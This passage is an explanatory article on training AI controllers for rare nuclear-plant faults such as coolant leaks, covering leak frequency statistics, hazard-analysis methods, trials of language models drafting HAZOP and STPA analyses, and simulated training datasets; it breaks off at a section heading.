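# Training AI control systems for rare plant faults such as coolant leaks

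## What an AI controller does in a plant, and why its records contain few leaks

An AI controller is a trained model that sets, or advises on, what an industrial plant does next, such as how far a valve opens, how fast a pump turns or how much power a reactor makes. Engineers train it mostly on sensor records and simulations. The sensor records contain plenty of detail about normal operation but very little about dangerous faults, which are rare and which plant owners spend heavily to prevent. To prepare a controller for a coolant leak, engineers therefore have to train it for an event that barely appears in its records, and then find a way to check the result.

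Nuclear power plants are a good place to study the problem, because their regulators have counted leaks for decades and published the counts.

### One cooling loop and three ways to lose its water

In a pressurised-water reactor (PWR), the most common kind of power reactor, pumps drive water round two to four closed loops to carry heat out of the core. In each loop, the water leaves the reactor vessel through a wide pipe called the hot leg, runs through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator, and returns through a pump and the cold leg. Its heat boils a separate body of water outside the tubes, and the steam turns the turbine. The loop water reaches about 320 °C without boiling because the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam joined to one hot leg, holds the loop at roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure. The main pipes of a typical three-loop plant have inside diameters of 27.5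 to 31 inches, according to Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The core needs this water even when the reactor is off, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first several per cent of full power. Without water around it, the fuel overheats and can melt. A make-up system replaces small losses. A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a break or leak that lets water escape faster than the make-up system can replace it.

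A small leak, say a few gallons a minute through a cracked weld, barely changes the most prominent readings. When the water level in the pressuriser starts to fall, the control system adds water and the level recovers. The leak shows in the water balance, because more water goes into the loop than comes out by the proper route. Later the drain sumps fill faster, and humidity and airborne radioactivity rise inside the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor. Sallaberry and colleagues assume in their calculations that a PWR can detect a leak of one gallon per minute, and they add that real detection systems do better.

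A large break is easy to recognize because pressure in the loop collapses within seconds, much of the water flashes to steam, and the pressure and temperature in the containment jump.

In a steam generator tube rupture, one of the thin tubes fails and loop water pours into the steam side instead of into the containment, so the containment instruments show nothing unusual. Loop pressure and pressuriser level fall, the water level in one steam generator rises without extra feedwater, and radiation readings rise on the steam lines and the condenser exhaust. The leak is modest in size, but it lets radioactive water bypass the containment, and it requires a different response from a pipe break of the same size.

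No single instrument is enough to tell which of these is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open. The pressuriser level rose while the loop was losing water, and the operators, who took the high level to mean there was too much water, cut back the emergency injection. A model that combines dozens of readings could plausibly help with that kind of diagnosis, which is much of its appeal.

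### Control system, protection system, operators

Three things act on a plant's readings. The normal control system continuously adjusts valves, heaters and rods to hold level, pressure and power at their set values. The protection system is separate, conventional equipment that acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, by shutting down the reactor or starting emergency cooling. US rules require enough emergency cooling to handle a complete break of the largest pipe in the loop, an event that the NRC's *White Paper on Continued Applicability of NUREG-1903* calls "extremely unlikely". The operators watch both systems, follow written procedures and take over when they need to.

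A model can join this arrangement with very different amounts of power. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned reports on the subject from Adelard, a safety consultancy, and Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sorts systems into four levels of authority, with a relative risk for each. For a coolant leak, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Does the model act? | Relative risk | What it might do about a leak |
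|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | No | Low | Display an estimate of how much water is missing |
| Advisory | No | Low | Recommend closing a particular valve |
| Limited control | Yes | Medium | Adjust make-up flow itself, within a fixed band |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | High | Choose and carry out the whole response |

The risk column shows only relative risk. Adelard warns that an informative or advisory system could still be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. A display that reads "no leak" during a tube rupture would mislead them in this way. Adelard therefore adds a second scale, which combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it. It rates a model failure with a significant effect on safety functions as medium if the failure is detectable and high if it is not. Undetectable failures include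 output that is plausible but wrong. Adelard advises developing and trying out assurance methods for levels up to limited control before tackling full autonomy.

The protection system reduces the danger, but only for some leaks. A large break crosses the limits almost at once, and conventional equipment responds regardless of the model's output. A small leak can stay within the limits for a long time, and a controller that has learned to hold the pressuriser level steady will add water, which hides the main symptom. An ordinary controller does this too, but its designers know the rule it follows. The most important faults for an AI controller are therefore slow, ambiguous leaks and any fault that its own actions make worse before the protection system acts.

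### How a model learns from plant data

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) divides machine learning into three broad types, and the shortage of recorded leaks affects each at a different point.

In supervised learning, every training example is labelled with the answer the model should give. Engineers might label one hour of sensor readings "normal" and another "tube rupture", so the training data must include ruptures. Training then adjusts the model until its answers match the labels.

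Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. Engineers often use it to fit a model to readings from normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings depart from the pattern. They can build this model without data from leaks, but it cannot identify the fault. They also still need leak data to test whether the alarm works.

In reinforcement learning, the model searches for actions that score well on a reward function, a formula that defines its goal by scoring results. The reward might rise when power stays close to its target and fall with each unnecessary rod movement. The search involves many bad attempts, so training for hazardous systems takes place in a simulator.

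Engineers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training data, then use validation data, often a sample set aside from the same collection, to check progress and choose between versions. Test data, which should be completely independent of the other two sets, are used to measure how well the finished model performs. The consultancy Adelard asks that training data represent the task in both the kinds of case and their proportions. Taken literally, this means that a power plant's training data would contain almost no leaks. Adelard allows test data to have a different mix, so they may include a much higher proportion of leaks than occurs in real operation.

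Most of the systems discussed here stop learning before they go into service. A model that kept learning in service could adapt as the plant ages, but its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. However, a fixed model can't learn about a fault missing from its training until somebody retrains it.

### What plants use in 2026

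Most of the AI now arriving in US nuclear plants handles paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI tools this year and that most accepted. Atomic Canyon released one product, NIVA, in August after trials at Constellation Energy's plants. Another company, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners for its tools, which search old records and help staff file regulatory documents. Both companies' language models give their output to people and, in the magazine's words, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". On the four-level scale they are informative or advisory.

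One learned controller has moved a control rod in a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment on PUR-1, a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first used an automatic control loop to adjust the reactor's power from Idaho, then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran inside physics simulation software. Instructions travelled through a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia and moved an auxiliary control rod without anyone in Indiana touching the rods. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) also reports that the team used a reinforcement learning model. The laboratory calls the experiment a first without naming a country, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates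 Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits the claim to the United States.

This was limited control in Adelard's sense. The model's task was to smooth out small power fluctuations, and the reactor's own safety system could still overrule it. The experiment also could not have been informative about PWR-type leaks. PUR-1 produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). Natural circulation cools it (*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, 2026), so it has no coolant pumps driving water round a high-pressure loop. PUR-1 is useful because of its all-digital control equipment, the first that the NRC has licensed in a US reactor.

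A related project at the same reactor gives a clearer picture of how a learned controller can work from the inside. Chatzidakis (2026), who is the reactor's associate director, sets out a chain of steps:

1. A classifier identifies the reactor's state, such as start-up or constant power, while other models reconstruct what the sensors ought to read and flag differences.
2. Fixed rules limit the list of control actions open to the system.
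3. A forecasting model predicts how the reactor would behave after each of those actions.
4. A scoring system rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest.

The fourth step depends heavily on the third. If a leak has changed how the plant responds, a forecasting model trained without leak data may predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action. Chatzidakis notes, in discussing the detection of cyberattacks on the reactor, that the amount of abnormal data can limit what such models achieve. The amount of leak data can limit them in the same way.

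More ambitious designs have run only in simulation. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), for example, describes a reinforcement learning supervisor that sets the power of a salt-cooled reactor and schedules its pump maintenance, but the reactor is a concept and the supervisor runs on a simplified model of it. None of the systems described here controls the coolant of a working power reactor. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase of regulating and deploying such systems.

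### How often leaks happen

Suppose a certain leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation at one reactor. Across the 94 US reactors, it would occur about once every 11 years. A model trained on a decade of records from the whole fleet would probably have one example or none.

The real figures are close to this. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed the reports that US plants had to file after unplanned shutdowns from 1988 to 2022. They measured exposure in reactor-critical-years, each equal to 8,760 hours with the chain reaction running. They counted five very small LOCAs in 3,125 reactor-critical-years across all US plants. These are leaks large enough to cause a shutdown but small enough that the make-up system can roughly keep pace. Three of the five happened before 1992. They also counted three steam generator tube ruptures in 2,077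 reactor-critical-years at PWRs.

For events this rare the authors estimate the rate by adding half an event to the count and dividing by the exposure, a standard statistical correction that keeps a count of zero from turning into a rate of zero. For tube ruptures, over a baseline period that ends in 2020, this gives

(3 + 0.5) / 1,962 = 0.0018 per reactor-critical-year,

or once in about 560 years at a single reactor. US PWRs together ran for 56.8 critical years in 2022, so at that pace the fleet would see a tube rupture about once a decade. The same sum for very small LOCAs gives just under 1 in 1,000, and one event in about 12 years across all US reactors.

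Neither event occurred between 2013 and 2022, but this is weak evidence that the plants have become safer in this respect. If tube ruptures occur at random at the rate above, the chance of seeing none in the 592 critical years that PWRs ran in that decade is e^(−592 × 0.0018), or about 35 per cent.

Larger breaks are much rarer, and the figures for them are estimates rather than counts. Sallaberry and colleagues reproduce these estimates, which an expert panel made for the NRC in the 2000s. The table gives the panel's mean yearly frequency for one PWR after 25 years of operation. Each row includes all the larger breaks below it. The last column shows the average number of years until one such break in the present US fleet of PWRs, calculated as 1 / (frequency × 56.8).

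| Flow of at least (gallons per minute) | Equivalent hole | Frequency per reactor per year | Average wait, all US PWRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 inch | 7.3 in 1,000 | 2.4 years |
| 1,500 | 1.6 inches | 6.4 in 10,000 | 28 years |
| 5,000 | 3 inches | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1,100 years |
| 25,000 | 7 inches | 1.6 in 1 million | 11,000 years |
| 100,000 | 14 inches | 2.0 in 10 million | 88,000 years |
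| 500,000 | 31 inches | 2.9 in 100 million | 610,000 years |

The first row looks too high for today's plants. It implies about 15 leaks in the exposure over which Johnson and Ma found three tube ruptures and two stuck-open relief valves at PWRs. The comparison is loose because they don't list small pipe breaks as a separate event group. About 97 per cent of the first row comes from parts other than pipes, a group that includes the steam generator tubes.

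Analysts calculate the frequencies in the lower rows by multiplying the rate at which cracks and minor leaks turn up by the probability that such a flaw grows into a break of a given size. They can observe the rate, but nobody has observed that growth in the big pipes, so the probability comes largely from expert judgement. For a PWR's hot leg, one of the panel's reference calculations used 3.46 flaws per 10,000 years. Multiplying that by a 1.67 in 1,000 chance of a half-inch hole gives about 6 in 10 million per year, and multiplying it by a 3.23 in 1 million chance of a complete break gives about 1 in a billion. For pipe breaks, the panel's high and low estimates in each size class differ by a factor of about a thousand. Sallaberry and colleagues redid the analysis for pipes wider than six inches with data up to 2024 and got frequencies at least ten times lower for the three largest classes.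 The correction hardly matters for training a model, because there are no real examples to train on whether the expected wait is 11,000 years or 110,000.

More data exist for small leaks. By the same count, light-water reactors worldwide had 962 leaks through the walls of primary-circuit pipes between 1970 and 2024, 603 of them in pipes an inch wide or less. Only 24 failures reached 100 gallons per minute, and none of those was in a pipe wider than six inches. There are therefore a tolerable number of examples of drips, few of leaks that cause a shutdown, and none of the accident that determines the size of the emergency cooling system.

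Even the events that did happen make poor training material. Johnson and Ma worked from written event reports, which cannot replace second-by-second readings from hundreds of sensors. The events are also spread over plants of different designs and ages, and they are rare even among unplanned shutdowns. The same PWRs had 1,971 ordinary unplanned shutdowns, about 650 for every tube rupture. If each rupture contributed an hour of readings, ruptures would make up about one reading in six million, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99998 per cent of the time.

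Three tube ruptures in 35 years are too few to divide usefully into training, validation and test sets. With one rupture in each set, a model could pass the test by recognising a single rupture. Engineers therefore simulate nearly all the leaks that a model trains on, but they can simulate only leaks that somebody has thought of.

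## Listing the faults, and estimating how many are missing from the list

Engineers decide which leaks to simulate by doing a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a plant can cause harm. If they leave out a fault, the AI controller is neither trained nor tested on it, so it can still get a perfect test score.

Four methods are common in this kind of work. They have different starting points, and a coolant leak looks rather different in each.

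### One leak, four methods

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a series of meetings in which a team works through the plant's drawings one section at a time. Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s. The team agrees what should happen in a section, then combines guide words such as "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure, and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. For the make-up line, part of the worksheet might look like this:

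| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less flow | Worn pump, or a leak in the line itself | A small leak in the loop outpaces the supply | Low-level alarm in the pressuriser |
| More flow | Controller responding to a leak in the loop | The level stays normal and hides the leak | Water balance, sump level |
| Reverse flow | Check valve stuck open after the pump stops | Loop water runs back into low-pressure pipes outside the containment | Second check valve |

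Results like the "reverse flow" row justify the meetings. That row describes a leak outside the containment, where the emergency cooling system can't collect the lost water and pump it back.

The consultancy Primatech warns teams against working by rote from a standard set of deviations, because they will probably miss important ones. Pasman and Rogers add in *HAZOP* that the method has long represented human error and organisational failure poorly. Teams that work section by section can also easily overlook a fault that affects several sections at once. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor re-examined the HAZOP of a heavy-oil facility and found that it listed no plant-wide failures, such as a loss of power or of the compressed air that moves the valves. A study called a HAZOP may not follow the classical technique either. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies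 and found that practice departed substantially from it.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components and list the ways each one can fail, the effect of each failure, and how somebody would notice it. A relief valve might fail to open, open too early, leak, fail to close again, or send a false position signal. Many teams then score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide which failures deserve attention.

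Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but 24 to the second. A team that allocated simulation runs by this product could give very few to a severe but rare leak. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it is poor at finding accidents that require two failures.

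Probabilistic risk assessment handles combinations of faults better. Analysts first list initiating events, the faults that can start an accident, such as a pipe break or a pump trip. For each event, they draw a tree of the safety functions that must then work, and they use fault trees to trace the failure of each function to failures of components. For example, a fault tree might show that emergency injection fails after a small loss-of-coolant accident only if two pumps both fail.

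Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 in 100 occasions when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 in 10,000 occasions. If 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a software error in both sets of controls, both fail on about 6 in 10,000. Leaving that shared cause out of the fault tree underestimates the chance of both pumps failing by a factor of about six.

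Experienced analysts disagree about shared causes. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two fault trees for a reactor safety system that GE-Hitachi was designing. The vendor's tree included one common-cause software failure, and the team's included two. The two trees gave failure probabilities of the same magnitude, but this is weak confirmation because the team used the vendor's failure probabilities in its tree.

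Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to catch accidents in which every component works correctly but the components interact badly. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then map the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to harm in some circumstances, and write scenarios that explain how each could come about. For an AI controller that sets the make-up flow, the unsafe control actions might include these:

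| Command to add water | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Not given | The loop is leaking but the level reading is normal |
| Given | The added water hides a leak and nobody is told of it |
| Given too late | The pressuriser has already emptied |
| Stopped too soon | The level has risen only because steam is forming in the loop |

The "stopped too soon" row describes what the operators did at Three Mile Island. STPA is probably the most useful method for an AI controller, because analysts examine the controller's own commands and the readings behind them. It gives no frequencies, though, and an engineer still has to turn each row into a leak of a specific size, place and time before anyone can simulate it. Slow physical damage such as corrosion isn't a command, so it appears only if an analyst thinks of it while writing the scenarios.

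### Three kinds of gap

An *unlisted fault* is one that the hazard analysis did not identify, so it has no examples in the training or test data. A *misjudged fault* is on the list, but the engineers got its physics or its instrument readings wrong, so the simulated examples teach the model a false pattern. An *unlisted combination* is a set of listed faults that nobody considered together. Combinations are hard to cover because 100 single faults make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the faults in each combination can also vary in size and timing.

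The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 mainly involved a known fault that had been misjudged. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government risk assessment published in 1975, already included relief valves that fail to close again. A relief valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same designer, and the operators had cut back emergency injection when the pressuriser level rose. That reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning about the Davis-Besse incident.

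At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser's level reading was correct but misleading about how much water was in the rest of the loop. Steam escaping through the valve at the top of the pressuriser let water rise from below, and steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushed in more. A panel light went out when the valve lost its signal to open, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but it stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. The Kemeny commission also reported that the operators' training simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the loop pressure fell.

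An AI controller could learn the same mistake from the same kind of simulator. To avoid this, engineers have to simulate the instruments and their wiring as well as the water. Three Mile Island also involved a combination of faults, since closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The commission thought that the blockage added to the operators' confusion but did not greatly change the outcome.

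In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a second and more serious problem while repairing a nozzle on top of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the full pressure of the loop.

Engineers knew about both cracked nozzles and boric acid corrosion. The NRC had written to plants about the corrosion in 1988 and about nozzle cracks in 2001. But many expected coolant on the hot vessel head to boil away and leave dry deposits that would do little harm. The leak stayed below the plant's limit of one gallon a minute, and its signs appeared in unexpected places, with boric acid clogging the containment's air coolers and rust-coloured particles clogging the filters of its radiation monitors.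 The NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded in 2002 that the NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up on experience they already had. A controller that received only pressure, level and flow readings would have had very little evidence of the fault.

It is debatable which gap Davis-Besse belongs to, because the answer depends on how finely one describes a fault. Every plant's list included a break of that size as a LOCA, but plants had not separately analysed a hole that acid had eaten through the vessel head. The same difficulty arises in any attempt to count the missing faults.

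### How much do analysts miss?

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call identifying hazards the weakest link in risk assessment. Most measurements of how many faults are missed come from hospitals and the oil and chemical industries. Hospitals are useful here because they borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from industry and record many incidents.

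Shebl and colleagues recruited one team at each of two English teaching hospitals and had both analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They then compared the results with 22 incidents from the hospitals' own database. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 incidents and missed it for nine, or 41 per cent. The nine involved only two types of failure. Seven were doses that patients never received, the most common problem in the database, and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route. All the incidents had happened before the teams met, so the teams could have found them by checking the database.

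*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* gives a similar figure for lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, where the local FMEA did not anticipate 13 of 38 incidents (34 per cent). Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need to*, write that researchers looking back after an incident commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

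Accident reviews also show that hazard analyses miss causes. MacGregor summarises a review of 21 major US industrial incidents from 1998 to 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing factor was a failure to identify credible causes during the hazard analysis. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, attributes such failures to misapplied methods that leave hazards "either undetected or unappreciated".

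The share of accidents caused by unlisted faults probably makes fault lists look less complete than they are. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely faults and its analysts list 90 of them. If safeguards then stop nine out of ten accidents from the listed faults, those faults still cause nine accidents for every ten from the unlisted ones. Unlisted faults would therefore cause 53 per cent of the accidents, although the list was 90 per cent complete.

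Comparing teams avoids this bias. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a service that manages patients on blood thinners. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise and listed 61 risks, and the other spent six hours on a form of FMEA and listed 72. Each list contained fewer than half of the risks on the other. The same facilitators ran both sessions, which should have made the results more alike. Neither list overlapped much with the problems the service had already found through incident reviews, staff interviews and board meetings.

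The differences look smaller in MacGregor's comparison of HAZOP with a method that goes through the equipment in the order of the process flow. HAZOP teams listed 58 distinct causes of trouble at the heavy-oil facility and 67 at a gas well, compared with 93 and 119 for the other method. MacGregor advocates the other method, and a count of causes doesn't show how many matter. The HAZOP teams also named several problems with maintenance and equipment location that only people who worked at the site could have known about.

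Teams can also disagree about which faults are most important. Amendola, Christou and Fiori (2002) report on a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. Teams that ranked scenarios using probabilities could produce completely different rankings from teams that did not. If engineers can simulate only the top 50 scenarios, a fault near the bottom of the ranking will be left out, just as if it had never been listed.

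Nuclear plants get far more analysis than a hospital's antibiotic round, so their fault lists are probably more complete, but none of these studies measured how complete a nuclear plant's list is. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and sources of data, but *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies had used a single method.

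### Language models as extra analysts

A language model can draft a hazard analysis quickly. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A team could use such drafts to find faults it had overlooked, if enough of the rows are right.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same piping diagram and prompt. All four worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so at best about 13 were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, where an engineer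 might prefer equipment. For comparison, Pasman and Rogers cite a rule-based program from around 2000; reviewers judged 10 to 30 per cent of its scenarios correct and useful.

Results for STPA are mixed. Shorthill and colleagues gave GPT-4o a flow chart of a car's automatic emergency brake, and it mapped the control structure correctly without human feedback. But in an initial test, GPT failed to link the hazards to the scenarios that lead to a loss, so the team added an explicit instruction to the prompt. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that both ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* also found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that it could outperform human experts with careful design.

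One trial dealt directly with a coolant leak. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write two scenarios for a steam generator tube rupture at a Westinghouse-type pressurized water reactor, without giving it any plant documents. The simpler scenario was a single broken tube, and in the harder one the model added a stuck-open steam valve, a failed relief valve, and losses of instrument air and outside power. Human analysts might not have bothered to write down this plausible combination. The procedures and plant responses in the scenarios were technically coherent.

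Two of the pressure settings, 1,865 psi for starting emergency injection and 585 psi for isolating the steam lines, may not belong to the same plant design. If they don't, a simulation that used both would start its safety equipment at the wrong times, and an AI controller trained on it would learn the wrong sequence. The model then analysed how operators might fail in these scenarios. Two experts found that the analysis skipped required steps, mixed up terms from different methods, and used a failure-mode code that does not exist.

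Other trials show weaknesses that matter especially for small leaks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on 60 scenarios. The models were almost perfect when one sensor had crossed its limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several sensors had risen together and each was still below its limit. A slow leak can produce exactly this pattern, with sump level, humidity and make-up flow all slightly high.

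Models also have trouble judging how serious a fault is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of its 3,000 car-industry cases. In every case the car drove forward or applied torque when it shouldn't have, and the models had to describe the hazard and rate the risk. They were very good at naming the people in danger, but the best model's risk ratings scored only 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly placed 41.0 per cent of risky cases in the category needing no special safety measures, up from 14.9 per cent.

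Newer models are already in use and may well have lower error rates. It is still hard to tell how many real faults a model adds to a competent team's list, because most of these trials measured whether the output was right or resembled an expert's. Liang and Sin note that few industrial HAZOPs are available to check against.

The facilitators in MacGregor's cases did not fill in causes before a HAZOP meeting, because they did not want to lead the team. For the same reason, it seems better to let the engineers finish their own list before they see the model's, and then to check each new suggestion against the plant's drawings.

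### Estimating what is still missing

Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Analysts cannot list types they have not thought of, but two simple calculations give a rough idea of how much is missing.

One calculation compares two independent lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team lists A faults, another lists B, and m faults appear on both lists, then the second team found a share m/A of what the first had found. If it found the same share of everything, the total is about

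A × B / m.

Potts and colleagues ran two workshops, which produced lists of 61 and 72 risks with at most about 30 in common. This gives an estimated total of at least 61 × 72 / 30, or 146. The two lists together contain about 103 different risks, so at least 43 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough because teams tend to find the same obvious risks, which lowers it, and describe the same risk in different words, which raises it. When two of the researchers first tried to match the lists, they agreed only moderately about which risks were the same.

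The other calculation uses recorded events. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type not seen before:

chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of recorded events).

If a plant operator has records of 200 events and 14 types appear only once, the chance that the next event will be of a type not in the records is about 14 / 200, or 7 per cent. This estimate comes from removing each event in turn and checking whether the other 199 include one of the same type. For 14 of the events they don't, so each of those would have been a new type to an operator who had records of only the other 199.

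The algebra is short. Let type *i* have probability *pᵢ*, and let there be *N* events. The last event is new if it is of type *i* and none of the earlier ones was, which has the total probability

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1).

The expected number of types seen exactly once is *N* times this sum, because the single appearance could be in any of the *N* positions. Dividing the number of types seen once by *N* therefore gives the right answer on average.

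The estimate from any one set of records can be far from the true value. If *n₁* fault types appear once and *n₂* appear twice, the standard error is roughly √(*n₁*(1 − *n₁*/*N*) + 2*n₂*) / *N*. With 14 types seen once and, say, ten seen twice, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 13 per cent.

The 7 per cent figure also reflects only how often faults occur, not how serious they are. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance of being the next event adds almost nothing to it, even if that fault would melt the core.

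The method assumes that events are independent, the probability of each type stays the same, and the records include every event. None of these assumptions fully holds at real plants. One storm can cause several losses of power. After an accident, owners fix the cause, so that type becomes less likely to recur. A leak below the reporting limit, like the one at Davis-Besse, may never enter the records.

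The analysts must also define the types before they count. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, used 212 events that had threatened the cooling of US reactors during shutdowns, sorted into six types. The rarest type had six events, so no type appeared exactly once and the formula gives a zero chance of a new type, which is plainly too optimistic. If analysts split the 13 coolant losses by cause and location, several of the new types would probably contain a single event, and the estimate would rise. Even with six broad types, nuclear experts could not agree on how to tell two of them apart.

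A new plant has no operating history, so its engineers have to use records of events at older plants with different pipes, pumps and procedures. An AI controller also adds faults that the older plants could not have had, such as misreading a replacement sensor and closing a valve. For both reasons, an estimate based on the older plants' records is likely to be too low. Engineers can find some of the missing faults by searching a simulator automatically, but those that remain weaken any claim about the controller's reliability.

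## Making and weighting training data for faults that have rarely happened

Once engineers have a list of faults, they need sensor readings for each one. They can get these from the plant's own records, data shared by others, test rigs, and system codes, which are physics programs such as RELAP5 that calculate how a plant behaves during a fault.

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
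| The plant's own records | Real sensors, real noise, real operators | Leaks, apart from small ones |
| Shared or public data | More events, and a common test for rival models | A match to this plant's pipes and instruments |
| Test rigs | Measurements of water and steam under accident conditions | A whole plant at full size |
| System codes | As many leaks as anyone has time to run | Whatever the programmers left out |

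Adelard regards real data from the intended plant as the best evidence that a model's training resembled its actual job. But the model often matters most during faults, which make up a tiny part of the plant's records. For example, the real plant data in *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* covered one emergency shutdown of a main pump, with readings from 30 sensors. The data for all six types of accident came from a simulator.

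Nobody can run a full-scale experiment under accident conditions, as Khalifa University's *Harnessing AI to ensure safety at nuclear power plants* points out, so analysts use smaller facilities to check their computer models. These facilities can produce a lot of data on narrow questions, such as the critical heat flux, which is the rate of heating at which steam blankets a hot surface and its temperature rises sharply. The largest public collection of critical heat flux data has 24,579 measurements from 60 years of experiments, according to *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025). All of them came from simple tubes with water as the coolant, whereas the fuel in a power reactor is a bundle of rods with water flowing between them.

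Public data on whole accidents are mostly simulated too. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*, released 1,217 runs of the desktop simulator PCTRAN so that researchers could compare their models on the same accidents. The set, NPPAD, covers normal operation and 17 types of accident at a three-loop pressurised-water reactor.

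NPPAD is less useful for small leaks. Its smallest pipe leak is a one-square-centimetre hole, which would lose roughly 80 gallons a minute, assuming that flow is proportional to the hole's area and that a half-inch hole loses 100 gallons a minute. That is about 80 times the leak that a plant can detect from its water balance. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* reports that a statistical test flagged every sample from NPPAD's pipe leaks, but only about 71 per cent of samples from load rejections, in which demand for the plant's electricity suddenly drops. The perfect score isn't surprising for leaks this large.

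### Staged faults at a real reactor

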